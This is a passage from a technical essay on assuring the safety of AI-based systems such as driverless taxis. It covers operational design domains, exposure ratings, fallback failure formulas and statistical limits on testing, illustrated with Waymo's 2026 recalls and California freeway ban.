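Here f is how many times a year a system meets the condition, q is the chance that it then fails seriously, and T is the tolerable rate of harm from that condition. The highest permitted chance of failure is therefore T / f. In an invented example, a regulator tolerates one fatal failure in 10,000 years from each condition for a four-seat shuttle, and one in 100,000 years for a forty-seat shuttle, which could kill ten times as many people.

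| Condition | How often one shuttle meets it | Four seats: permitted failures | Forty seats: permitted failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 100 times a year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Ice storm | Once in 10 years | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Extreme gust | Once in 20,000 years | Every time | 1 in 5 |

In rain and ice, the larger shuttle has to be ten times more reliable, as an aviation or car engineer would expect. The gust is more like a condition in a building code. Only the large shuttle's designers have to account for it, because a shuttle that could do more harm has to handle a wider range of conditions safely.

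The same pattern appears in ISO 26262 itself. These are the levels for events that are difficult or impossible to control (C3), taken from the grid in Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*

| Severity | E1 (rarest) | E2 | E3 | E4 (most common) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | None | None | A | B |
| S2 | None | A | B | C |
| S3 | A | B | C | D |

Only the two most common classes of situation require an ASIL for the mildest injuries, but all four do for fatal ones. As severity rises, the standard requires stronger proof in common situations and also covers rarer ones. The range therefore widens with potential harm for cars too, although the stricter levels for common situations get most of the attention.

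Building engineers can use a simple cut-off because winds are easy to rank. A frame that survives the 3,000-year gust will generally survive weaker ones too, so setting a separate failure rate for each wind speed would add little. Engineers can't rank a fault in a car's towing mode against one in its motorway steering in this way. Fixing one doesn't fix the other, so each needs its own rating.

### Choosing between them for AI

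A cut-off works well for the physical parts of an AI system. If a taxi's computer can survive 50 °C, it can probably survive 40 °C, and designers can use weather records to choose the cut-off. A cut-off also suits conditions, such as deep water on a road, that the operator can't keep out and that would almost certainly cause serious harm beyond a certain level.

Testing only the most extreme conditions is less reliable for learned behaviour, even when the conditions are easy to rank. A network that recognises pedestrians in a downpour may still miss them in light rain at sunset, because of reflections or because the training data contained few such evenings. Developers therefore have to test throughout the range, and more thoroughly when the system could do more harm.

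Stronger proof is the better choice where the operator controls the conditions and most of the danger comes from failures inside them. Suppose a hospital uses AI to set doses of a mild painkiller for adults on one ward, and then wants to use it for a chemotherapy drug on the same ward. The potential harm is much greater, but the patients, nurses and pumps are the same. The hospital needs much better evidence that the doses are right for these patients, and would waste money making the system safe for newborns if the system never treats any.

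A driverless taxi needs to handle a wider range of conditions and meet a stronger standard of proof, because it can't avoid every rare condition and can also fail in ordinary traffic. If a regulator demands only the wider range, the taxi may handle ice storms but still hit cyclists on sunny days.

### Why rarity misleads for a fleet

The exposure discount in ISO 26262 is based on how often a single car meets a situation. The standard's guidance assigns the exposure rating E1 to situations that most drivers meet less than once a year. If each taxi in a fleet the size of Waymo's, about 4,500 cars, met such a situation once every two years, the fleet would meet it about 2,250 times a year, or about six times a day.

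This may not matter much for a part that breaks at random. If the part is broken in 1 of every 100,000 of those situations, the fleet would have one crash in about 44 years. But if the cars share a software flaw that always causes a crash in that situation, there could be 2,250 crashes a year unless the company takes the fleet off the road. The low exposure rating also reduces the checking that might have found the flaw.

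The severity scale stops at S3, which covers fatal injuries, so an event that kills one person gets the same rating as a faulty update that kills thousands. The extra deaths therefore do not offset the exposure discount.

A rare situation can also affect many cars at once. A power cut might turn off a city's traffic lights only once in ten years, but if 1,000 driverless taxis are on the road at the time and their software can't cope, they all get stuck within minutes and may block fire engines. An average over ten years of driving doesn't show that these failures happen together.

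The discount is reasonable for a passenger judging the risk of a single trip, but not for a company deciding how carefully to check software that runs in every car. It is even less reasonable for deliberate attacks.

Aviation offers a better model for shared software because it considers failures across a whole fleet. The FAA defines an "extremely improbable" failure as one it doesn't expect during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of a type. Designers should also usually assume that the aircraft will encounter the conditions they designed it for. Together, these rules leave much less room to excuse a flaw because it rarely matters.

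A taxi company could copy this by rating exposure across its whole fleet, but nearly every situation would then be E4. With no driver to take over, every potentially fatal fault would require ASIL D, and the levels would no longer help engineers decide what to check first. It seems more practical to let rare exposure lower the required level for parts that wear out independently, but not for software that every car shares. Engineers could still check the most common situations first, but they would have to check the rare ones just as strictly.

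## Describing the range, restricting it and acting when the system leaves it

A taxi company can check rare situations as strictly as common ones only if its engineers have written down which situations the car may encounter. The company also needs that description to decide when to stop offering rides, and the car needs it to detect when conditions have become too difficult.

### Writing the range down

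Engineers start by choosing the attributes that affect safety, such as visibility, road surface, speed and the state of the cameras. They then set a limit for each, preferably one that a sensor can check. For example, a car can estimate whether visibility is at least 100 metres, but it can't measure whether visibility is "good".

Two conditions that are safe on their own can be dangerous together, so limiting each one separately isn't enough. Suppose a shuttle travels at 50 km/h and takes one second to react. On a dry road, where it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it stops within about 30 metres, so 50 metres of visibility is enough. On ice it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared and need about 110 metres, which is still safe on a clear day. But if the ODD permits both ice and visibility of 50 metres, the shuttle can be operating within its ODD and still be unable to stop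 in time. The engineers therefore have to add a rule that connects the attributes, for example that the shuttle must always be able to stop within the distance it can see.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* uses "taxonomy" for the attributes and their limits, and "ontology" for the relations between the attributes. The limits are often obvious, but relations that depend on a process as complex as the weather are almost impossible to define in advance. Engineers also cannot check every combination, because ten attributes with five levels each have almost 10 million.

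Deciding which combinations of conditions deserve attention requires knowing how often each condition occurs. The table describes a hypothetical shuttle and shows the safe range in a separate column.

| Attribute | Service range (offers rides) | Safe range (must not hurt anyone) | Exits from the service range during rides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | At least 100 m | Any | 6 a year |
| Road surface | Dry or wet | Dry, wet or icy | 1 a year |
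| Water on the road | None | Any depth | 1 a year |
| Cameras | All clear | One blocked | 2 a year |

The engineers also have to decide how to treat conditions that nobody listed. If everything unlisted counts as permitted, a police officer's hand signals are inside the range just because someone forgot to list them. For a system that could kill people, it is safer to treat unlisted conditions as outside the range. But the shuttle can follow that rule only if it detects that a condition is unlisted.

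### Where the description comes from

Experts usually write the list of conditions that make up a system's operational design domain (ODD). ISO 34503, an international standard for automated vehicles, groups these conditions under three headings: scenery, such as roads and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rain and darkness; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. ASAM's OpenODD format puts this kind of description in YAML, a structured text format that software can read, so a simulation tool can check whether a test scenario is inside the ODD.

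These formats are conventions, so they can't be scored for accuracy. Their advantage is that a regulator can read the list of attributes and challenge it. But experts can only list attributes they can name, so they will omit cases such as the rare traffic signs that a network misreads.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates two descriptions that car makers tend to merge. It uses "operational domain" for the conditions in which the whole AI-based system works, and "ODD" for the conditions in which its machine-learned part works. For a camera system that helps an aircraft land, the operational domain might include haze and a wet runway, while the neural network's ODD might specify the image's contrast and the runway's size in pixels. Engineers then have to trace one description to the other. If haze that the operational domain permits can push the contrast below the network's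 limit, another part of the system, or the pilot, has to handle those conditions. Tracing reveals some gaps that might otherwise be missed, but engineers still have to work out how haze affects the image.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center derive the range from recorded data instead. In their method, each recorded condition that belongs in the range becomes a point, surrounded by a bell-shaped score that is 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. The scores of all the points combine as follows:

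score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × …

If two nearby records each contribute 0.6, the combined score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84. A condition is inside the range if its score reaches a threshold, which the engineers set using records they held back. They might accept that 10% of those records will fall outside. If they also have records of conditions that don't belong in the range, the program narrows the nearby bells until those conditions score low.

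The researchers tested the method on two parts of ACAS X, a system under development that helps aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. They used 622,110 recorded states for the part that handles vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for the horizontal part. They already knew the true range, so they could check the result. Over 99% of the conditions that the method accepted were inside the true range. But with the 10% threshold, the method accepted only 59% of the test conditions inside the true range for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part, because large parts of the range contained no recorded states.

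A simpler method draws a boundary around the outermost data points, as if stretching an elastic sheet over them. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical range, this boundary still accepted 55% of the test points there. Their method was better at excluding the region, accepting 4.2% of those points, or 0.55% when they gave it examples from the excluded region.

The main weakness is that the derived range shows where data are plentiful, which isn't necessarily where the system is safe. If a fleet often drove through shallow floods and happened to avoid accidents, the range would include floods. The researchers also haven't tested what happens when conditions change after development or when someone labels the records wrongly. In a benchmark with five attributes and sparse data, the derived region overlapped the true one by less than 3% under the default settings and a fixed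 threshold. A taxi's surroundings have far more than five attributes.

The paper suggests that the highest score a known bad condition may receive could depend on how serious a failure would be. Aviation's assurance levels set the requirements for development work in the same way, but they don't specify a maximum score, so the engineers would have to choose and defend one.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* adds frequencies to a list of conditions drawn up by experts. The method divides the whole range of conditions into classes and gives each a probability. For a driverless train, one class might be a regional line with several short, sharp curves and a red signal at medium distance. Engineers couldn't assign a probability to every class by hand, so they specify how common each attribute is by itself and describe the dependencies between attributes with simple functions,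 such as one that makes high temperatures more likely in summer. An algorithm then calculates the probability of each class.

The paper uses a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs to show why frequencies matter. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. In Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats, the true accuracy is 90.7%. In earlier experiments on a simple example, the paper's author found that even a rough statistical model gave much better estimates than covering all combinations evenly. The train example shows how to build a large model.

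A system's average error rate can be acceptable even when its error rate for one group is not. The paper describes a hypothetical system that is allowed to miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the tracks. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million with dark skin. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but people with dark skin face twice the permitted risk. The paper proposes setting the limit for each group and testing each group separately.

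Rare conditions need the same treatment. If one ride in 10,000 meets a flooded lane, a taxi that drives into the water every time can still handle 99.99% of rides correctly. Random sampling would hardly reveal the problem. By the paper's formula, showing that a system fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 31,500 random tests, if the true rate is half that and a 5% chance of each kind of wrong verdict is acceptable. Only about three of those tests would include a flooded lane.

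The method also depends on choosing classes in which the system fails about equally often. The paper concedes that engineers can hardly do this systematically, and learned software makes it harder because a small visual detail can matter more than the weather. For a system that could do great harm, it seems best to start with a list from experts, use recorded data to find combinations they overlooked, and add frequencies last. None of these methods can reveal much about rare conditions, whose probabilities are largely guesses.

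### Hardening the system or restricting its use

When engineers find a condition that the system can't handle, they can harden the system, by improving its sensors, software or structure until it works safely in that condition, or restrict its use to exclude the condition. Restricting is usually much quicker, since a robotaxi company can close a road to its cars in minutes, while new software needs development and testing. But the company loses rides, and if it suspends service in fog in a city with 100 foggy days a year, it may lose too many to stay in business.

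The choice also depends on whether the condition is easier to recognise than to handle. Fog is hard to drive through but fairly easy to recognise, so a limit on visibility is practical. With a closed lane, recognising it is most of the task, because a car that could reliably do so could simply stay out. A rule against entering closed lanes therefore does little for a car that sometimes fails to see them. The company has to base the restriction on something the car can't mistake, such as all freeways, even though most of the journeys this rules out would have been safe.

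### What happens when the system leaves its range

A restriction also leaves the question of what happens when the system meets the forbidden condition anyway. In the simplest case, the yearly rate of serious harm outside the service range is

X = E × d × b

E is how many times a year the system leaves the range, d is the chance that it doesn't detect the exit, and b is the chance that the fallback fails.

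The invented shuttle leaves its service range 10 times a year. Suppose it misses 1 in 100 of these exits, and its separate emergency brake, which has its own radar, fails to prevent serious harm 1 time in 1,000. The shuttle then has 10 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.0001 serious accidents a year, or one in 10,000 years. If a larger shuttle could kill ten times as many people and the regulator wants expected deaths not to rise, the limit becomes one serious accident in 100,000 years. The operator can meet that limit by reducing exits to 1 a year, missed exits to 1 in 1,000, or brake failures to 1 in 10,000.

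This formula works only if the fallback doesn't depend on the system noticing the exit. The separate brake meets that condition, but many fallbacks don't. A shuttle that is supposed to pull over in fog won't do so if it hasn't noticed the fog. Serious harm can then follow from either failure:

X = E × [d × c + (1 − d) × b]

Here c is the chance that an unnoticed exit causes serious harm. The table uses the same figures for both kinds of fallback and sets c to 1, the worst case.

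| Change | Separate emergency brake | Fallback that waits for detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | Once in 10,000 years | Once in 9 years |
| A tenth as many exits | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 91 years |
| A tenth as many missed exits | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 50 years |
| A tenth as many fallback failures | Once in 100,000 years | Once in 10 years |

In the right-hand column, a better fallback hardly helps because most of the harm comes from exits the shuttle never detected. Better detection helps more, but only until failed fallbacks cause as much harm as undetected exits. Reducing the number of exits is the only change that offsets the whole tenfold increase in harm by itself.

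The left-hand column also relies on the unstated assumption that the brake fails independently of the detector. If the fog that hides the exit from the cameras also makes the brake fail half the time, the rate rises from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 20 years. The generators at Fukushima had the same weakness, because the earthquake that made them necessary also caused the tsunami that flooded them.

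A restriction reliably reduces exits only where the operator controls the condition. A stricter weather limit can increase them. If the operator raises the minimum visibility from 100 to 300 metres, the shuttle might leave its range because of fog 30 times a year instead of 6. Each of these exits starts in thinner fog, which makes it easier to pull over. But the stricter limit makes people safer only if the combined chance, per exit, of a missed exit or a failed fallback falls to less than a fifth of its previous level. Restriction therefore makes safety depend more on detection and fallback, and a company that restricts a dangerous system needs evidence that both work.

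### What happened to Waymo's taxis

Waymo's taxis shut down during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Stopping is a sensible fallback for one car on a quiet street, but a poor one for hundreds of cars in the same city at once.

A fallback that relies on human help is also weakest when many cars need it at once. Suppose 500 stopped cars each need two minutes of help from one of 25 remote helpers. The last car waits about 40 minutes, even if the same team normally responds immediately. An estimate of b based on ordinary days, when cars need help one at a time, will be badly wrong for a power cut.

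The flood case began on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded road in San Antonio, according to Transport Topics. The speed limit was 40 mph. Waymo told NHTSA that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and drove on at reduced speed. The car recognised the danger, but slowing down was not enough to reach a safe state.

Waymo restricted its service the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads that might flood. Four days later its safety board decided to recall 3,791 cars. These measures meant the cars left their intended range of conditions less often, but didn't make them stop for deep water. In May, NHTSA still listed the final remedy as under development.

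CBS News reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas the same month because its cars were entering flooded streets. That suggests the weather limits hadn't kept every car off those streets. Such limits are hard to set well because a forecast covers a whole district, while water can collect in a single underpass.

The freeway cases were mostly detection failures. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to improve how the service recognised and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction.

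Waymo said that in the May incidents its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Detection alone may therefore not be enough, because the software could recognise a construction zone and still put avoiding other hazards first.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also expanded remote assistance for cars that entered a zone anyway. This remedy was more complete than the weather limits because it covered detection, response and fallback. Waymo began installing the software on 16 June and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

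The problem came back in the autumn. On 5 November three cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another car tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Rivers adds that this car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its path.

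California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, for both testing and paid rides. The department said the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. It also noted that the latest incidents had followed an earlier restriction and corrective measures, CBS News reports. Waymo then restricted freeway driving in its other markets too.

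The recall over closed lanes, filed on 19 November, covered all 4,488 driverless cars, and Waymo was still working on the remedy. Keeping the cars off freeways is a much broader restriction than the weather limits of April, but it is also much easier to enforce, because a car that can't reliably recognise a closed freeway lane can still follow a map that contains no freeways. It may still encounter lanes closed with cones on city streets, although usually at lower speeds.

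Waymo filed a second recall that day because of a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The Straits Times reports that the car had followed the officer's directions, but then something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished updating the software on 6 November.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall for a similar mistake. Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus would sometimes move again while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A fallback therefore needs a rule for when it ends, and losing sight of an officer shouldn't count as permission to drive on.

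Waymo had already updated the software on every affected car when it filed the school bus recall in December 2025. In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether that fix had failed, because most of the violations it was looking into had happened after Waymo said the fix was in place. It is easy to verify that every car has a fix, but that isn't evidence that the fix works.

### What to watch after release

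The operator needs to count how often its cars leave the service range, how often they detect that they have left it, and what they do next. It can use these counts to estimate E, d and b long before there are enough crashes to study. The 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November caused no collisions, but they revealed a problem that would not have shown up in injury figures. Waymo's favourable overall crash statistics also can't show whether its cars are safe around road workers.

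A car's own log is a poor source for d, because an exit that the car didn't notice won't be marked as an exit. The operator has to compare the log with something independent, such as road authorities' records of closures, police reports or a later review of the camera footage. If the fleet passed 200 closures and the cars recognised 190, the estimate for d is 5%, whereas using the log alone would give zero. Outside reports are also useful, such as the video of the November incident with the Highway Patrol, which spread widely on social media.

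The definition of a near miss should not depend on luck. A car that enters a construction zone while the workers are on a break has made the same mistake as one that enters while they are on the road. If the operator records only the second case, it will underestimate the danger. The operator should count every entry into the zone and record separately how close the car came to a person.

Conditions can also drift without any single alarming event. Suppose a taxi fails on 1 in 100,000 dry rides and 1 in 1,000 wet ones. If wet rides increase from 5% to 15% of the total, the overall failure rate becomes about 2.7 times higher, although the software hasn't changed. An operator whose ODD states how often each condition is expected can compare those frequencies with the fleet's records each month and recalculate the expected failure rate. Otherwise, it may not notice the drift until there is an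 accident.

The German Aerospace Center's method could help with gradual changes, because its score falls smoothly as conditions move away from the recorded data. The researchers suggest using the score to create warning zones, where a system can slow down or alert an operator before it reaches the limit. But the score covers only the attributes in the model, so it might warn of unusually thick fog but not of an officer's hand signals, if nobody included those.

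### When to widen the range again

California will lift its freeway ban only once Waymo has provided evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The amount of evidence required isn't in the public statements, but the incident figures give a rough idea of it.

The fleet had 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, or about one every 3.6 days. For the regulator to be 95% confident that a fix has cut this rate to a tenth, the fleet would have to drive as much as before for about 109 days without an incident, assuming incidents are independent. Eleven days without an incident would show only that the rate had fallen. Because incidents tend to cluster, as they did on 9 November, even 109 days may be too short.

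Returning gradually is safer, but evidence comes in more slowly. With a tenth of the former freeway driving, the same test would take about three years. The first stage can show that a fix fails badly, but it can't confirm that a rare failure has become ten times rarer.

Companies can speed this up by seeking out the difficult condition. Test cars can drive past known closures every night with a human at the wheel to take over if the car makes a mistake, so the company can measure missed closures with much less risk to road workers. CBS News reports that Waymo planned to continue freeway testing this way. The results will contain far more closures than ordinary driving does, so engineers have to weight them by how often each kind of closure really occurs. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* describes how to do this and warns that the weighting also changes how certain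 the result is.

The operator also has to check that the new evidence covers the range it wants to reopen. Tests on Phoenix freeways provide little evidence of how the cars respond to the cones and signs in another state. In August 2026, soon after its cars had returned to freeways, Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Adding new places soon after a fix makes it harder to tell whether later failures come from the old fault or the new surroundings. Keeping the area and fleet size constant until the fix has passed its test would delay some rides, but it would let the company compare failure rates before and after the fix.

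## Proving safety across the range

A run of 109 incident-free days would show that Waymo's freeway fix works, but that evidence would cover only one kind of situation. A company that claims its system is safe across a wide range of conditions needs similar evidence for each condition, and the more harm the system could do, the more evidence each one requires.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system passes n independent tests without a failure. If its failure rate were p, the chance of passing them all would be (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, they can claim a rate below about 1 in 1,000. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the same claim requires about 4,700 tests.

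For a protective system that acts only occasionally, the amount of testing can be manageable. The lower end of SIL 4 allows one failure in 10,000 uses, which takes 30,000 tests without a failure to demonstrate. Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion flight hours, is far harder to demonstrate. It takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years of continuous flight for a single aircraft. If 1,000 aircraft of one type each flew 60,000 hours before retiring, their combined flight time would be 2% of what is needed.

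### Why testing alone can't reach the strictest limits

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail in one of a billion ten-hour flights. The first failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear if one copy were tested, or 114 years if 10,000 were tested at once. Even then, a single failure would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

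Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement would still take too long. Butler and Finelli tried this with published data on six programs. In one of them, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to about 1 in 1,300 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the figure ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

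They found an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. A program that gets one input a day, and can be tested on each input in a tenth of a second, could reach the target after about 1.3 years of testing. This approach might suit software that sets a patient's daily dose, but not a car that has to react many times a second. The tester also has to check whether each answer was right, which can take much longer than running the program.

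Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run without failure should give it an even chance of running for the same length of time again before it fails. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours must therefore first watch a billion failure-free hours.

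Other evidence can strengthen the case, but less than one might expect. If a company's last ten products were all extremely reliable, Littlewood and Strigini's formula still gives a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't be. Independent teams can write separate versions of a program, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality.

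In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of the debate after 20 years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argued that the limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and the evidence available for it. They rejected the reading of some engineers, who had cited the paper as setting a fixed numerical limit. They also argued against treating good development practice as a substitute for proof. If nobody can show that a system meets its requirement, the authorities can refuse to allow it, or openly accept a less strict requirement as a decision about risk.

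### How far driverless cars have come

Driverless cars have an easier target if the standard is human driving. The US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, or about one every 3.7 million hours at 25 mph. In *Driving to Safety*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2016, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is no worse than human drivers. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years. Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven 1.3 million miles at the time.

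By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's data page. About 100 million of those came in the first half of 2026, judging by the December total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The fleet has almost reached RAND's lower figure, which seemed out of reach for test driving ten years earlier. At the same pace, driving RAND's higher figure of 8.8 billion miles would take 44 years.

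Waymo's mileage alone doesn't prove the claim about deaths. A single death would raise the required mileage from 275 million to about 435 million. Waymo's page also counts deaths together with serious injuries, and the company changed its software many times, so earlier versions drove most of the miles.

### Testing each condition separately

The saving from seeking out a difficult condition can be calculated. Suppose the condition occurs on a share w of trips and may add at most b to the overall rate of serious failures per trip. The system may then fail in at most b/w of the trips on which it meets the condition. By the rule of three, showing this takes about

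n = 3w / b

failure-free tests.

For example, suppose a self-driving taxi meets a closed lane on 1 trip in 1,000, and the safety target allows closed lanes to cause at most one serious failure in 10 million trips. The taxi can then fail seriously at no more than 1 closure in 10,000. To show that it meets this limit, the company needs 30,000 closure tests without a serious failure. In ordinary service, the taxi would need 30 million trips to encounter that many closures.

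Thirty million trips would take over a year at the rate Waymo reported in the Los Angeles Times, half a million trips a week. Twenty test cars that each passed 15 lane closures a night would finish the tests in 100 nights. But the tests cover only closed lanes, so the company still needs ordinary driving to show that the taxi is safe on its other trips.

Rarer conditions need fewer tests. With the same limit, 30 clean tests are enough for a condition that occurs on 1 trip in a million. If a condition occurs less often than once in 10 million trips, the taxi could fail every time without exceeding the limit, as the small shuttle could in the extreme gust.

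The formula also shows why a system that could do more harm needs more tests. Suppose ten conditions each occur on 1 trip in 1,000, and together they are allowed to cause one serious failure per million trips. If they share this allowance equally, each needs 30,000 tests, for a total of 300,000. If the company widens the range to 20 such conditions, each condition's share halves and it needs 60,000 tests, for a total of 1.2 million. If a regulator then makes the limit ten times stricter because the new taxi carries ten times as many people, the total rises to 12 million.

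The company could run fewer tests if it dropped the separate limits. With the original ten conditions, 3,000 tests of each without a failure would show with 95% confidence that all ten together stay within one failure in a million trips. But one condition could then account for all the permitted failures, and the taxi might get 1 closure in 1,000 wrong. Separate limits are worth the extra tests where the same people, such as road workers, face the same condition every day.

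Even with a separate limit for each condition, a system has up to a 5% chance of passing each one when it shouldn't. If there are 20 conditions and the system is poor at all of them, it is quite likely to pass at least one by luck. To be 95% confident about all 20 at once, the company needs to run about twice as many tests of each.

### What the saving depends on

The calculation assumes that the list of conditions is complete. Suppose the engineers omitted a condition that occurs on one trip in a million and always causes a serious failure. That condition alone would cause ten times as many serious failures as the limit for closed lanes allows, and no amount of testing at lane closures would reveal it.

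A company can use the surprises its cars have already met to estimate how much it has missed. Under the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of surprises. If a fleet has recorded 1,000 surprises and 40 kinds appeared only once, the next surprise has about a 4% chance of being a new kind. The estimate depends on which surprises the engineers treat as the same kind.

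The shares also have to be right. If closed lanes turn out to occur on 3 trips in 1,000 instead of 1, the 30,000 tests support a limit of 3 failures in 10 million trips rather than 1. A company that moves into a city with more roadworks would have to recalculate.

Finally, the tests have to resemble the situations the taxi will meet. A taxi that passes the same row of cones 30,000 times shows very little about how it would handle other closures. The company should sample from the real variety of layouts, lighting and traffic, including awkward closures where a cone has fallen over or a sign faces the wrong way. If it removes those because they look unusual, the clean record covers only the easy closures.

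### Combinations of conditions

Combinations of conditions are too numerous to test one by one, so software testers often ensure only that every pair of conditions, such as rain and darkness, appears together in at least one test. With ten attributes that can each take five values, that requires a few dozen tests. This is a good way to find faults such as a camera that fails in rain at night, but it can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

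Testing combinations of conditions also provides little evidence about failure rates. Forty tests without a failure show only that the rate is below 7.5%, at 95% confidence, and only if the testers drew the tests at random from real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* points out that this approach ignores how often each combination occurs.

These frequencies can't be calculated by multiplying separate shares when the conditions are linked. If 30% of trips take place at night and 1 in 1,000 trips meets a closed lane, multiplying gives 3 in 10,000 that meet a closed lane at night. But road crews often work at night to avoid traffic. If all the closures are at night, the true share is more than three times as high, and so is the number of tests required.

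A practical approach is to test pairs of conditions to find faults, then use most of the remaining tests for combinations that are either common or physically plausible causes of serious harm. Low sun and a wet road should be tested together because the reflections affect the cameras. A flat tyre probably doesn't need to be tested with low sun, although a learned system can behave in unexpected ways that make such judgements wrong.

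### Failures between the tests

A driverless taxi that handles a downpour may still fail in light rain. Littlewood and Strigini point out that engineers can't assume continuity even in ordinary software, which fails under particular, non-obvious combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. For learned software, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* cites a network that mistook a panda for a gibbon, and suggests that testers can always find such counterexamples.

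The rule of three requires tests chosen at random, although it doesn't assume continuity. Suppose a network fails only when visibility is between 62 and 63 metres. Testers who check 50, 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 metres will never find the fault, however often they repeat the tests. If they instead choose visibilities at random between 50 and 100 metres, each test has a 2% chance of falling in the range where the network fails, and 150 tests have about a 95% chance of finding the fault.

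Some testers look inside the network instead, for example by measuring what share of its artificial neurons the tests have activated. According to the same paper, this can point to systematic errors but doesn't prove that the system works in its intended surroundings. A set of easy images might activate every neuron.

Repairs raise a similar difficulty because developers can't correct a single faulty line in a neural network. They usually retrain it, which can change its behaviour in conditions unrelated to the fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned that even in ordinary software, there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a system. After retraining a taxi to recognise closed lanes, the company therefore has to repeat its tests for cyclists, school buses and rain.

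### What simulation can add

Simulation makes it practical to repeat millions of tests after every change. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that faster computers had made very long test runs feasible, but that doubts would then shift to the test equipment and the method for judging whether each result is correct. A simulator that renders wet cones too brightly will produce wrong results however many tests it runs.

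The taxi's real failure rate is at most its failure rate in simulation plus the share of cases that it passes in simulation but would fail on the road. Suppose engineers repeat 300 simulated closures on a test track and get the same result every time. By the rule of three, the simulator could still be too lenient in up to 1% of cases. So even after a billion simulated tests without a failure, the company can claim only that the taxi fails at fewer than about 1 closure in 100.

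To support a claim of 1 in 10,000 this way, the engineers would have to repeat 30,000 closures on the track, as many as they would need without a simulator. Simulation saves real tests only if each comparison provides more information than pass or fail. If the simulated and measured stopping distances always agree to within half a metre, and the simulated taxi always stops with ten metres to spare, an error that small is unlikely to change the outcome. The engineers still need reason to believe that the agreement holds in conditions they haven't compared.

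Searching for failures is a safer use of simulation. If the taxi misreads a closure in simulation, the engineers can rebuild that closure on the track and see whether the failure is real. An inaccurate simulator may waste their time with false alarms, but it can create false confidence only if they treat a search that finds no failures as proof of safety.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers covers 56.7 million driverless miles. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo (2025) published it as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They compared 11 types of crash, using mandatory reports to the federal regulator for Waymo's crashes and state police records and mileage data for human crash rates. According to Waymo's summary, its cars' injury crash rates were lower than human drivers'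 by 92% for pedestrians, 82% for cyclists and for motorcyclists, and 96% for collisions between vehicles at intersections.

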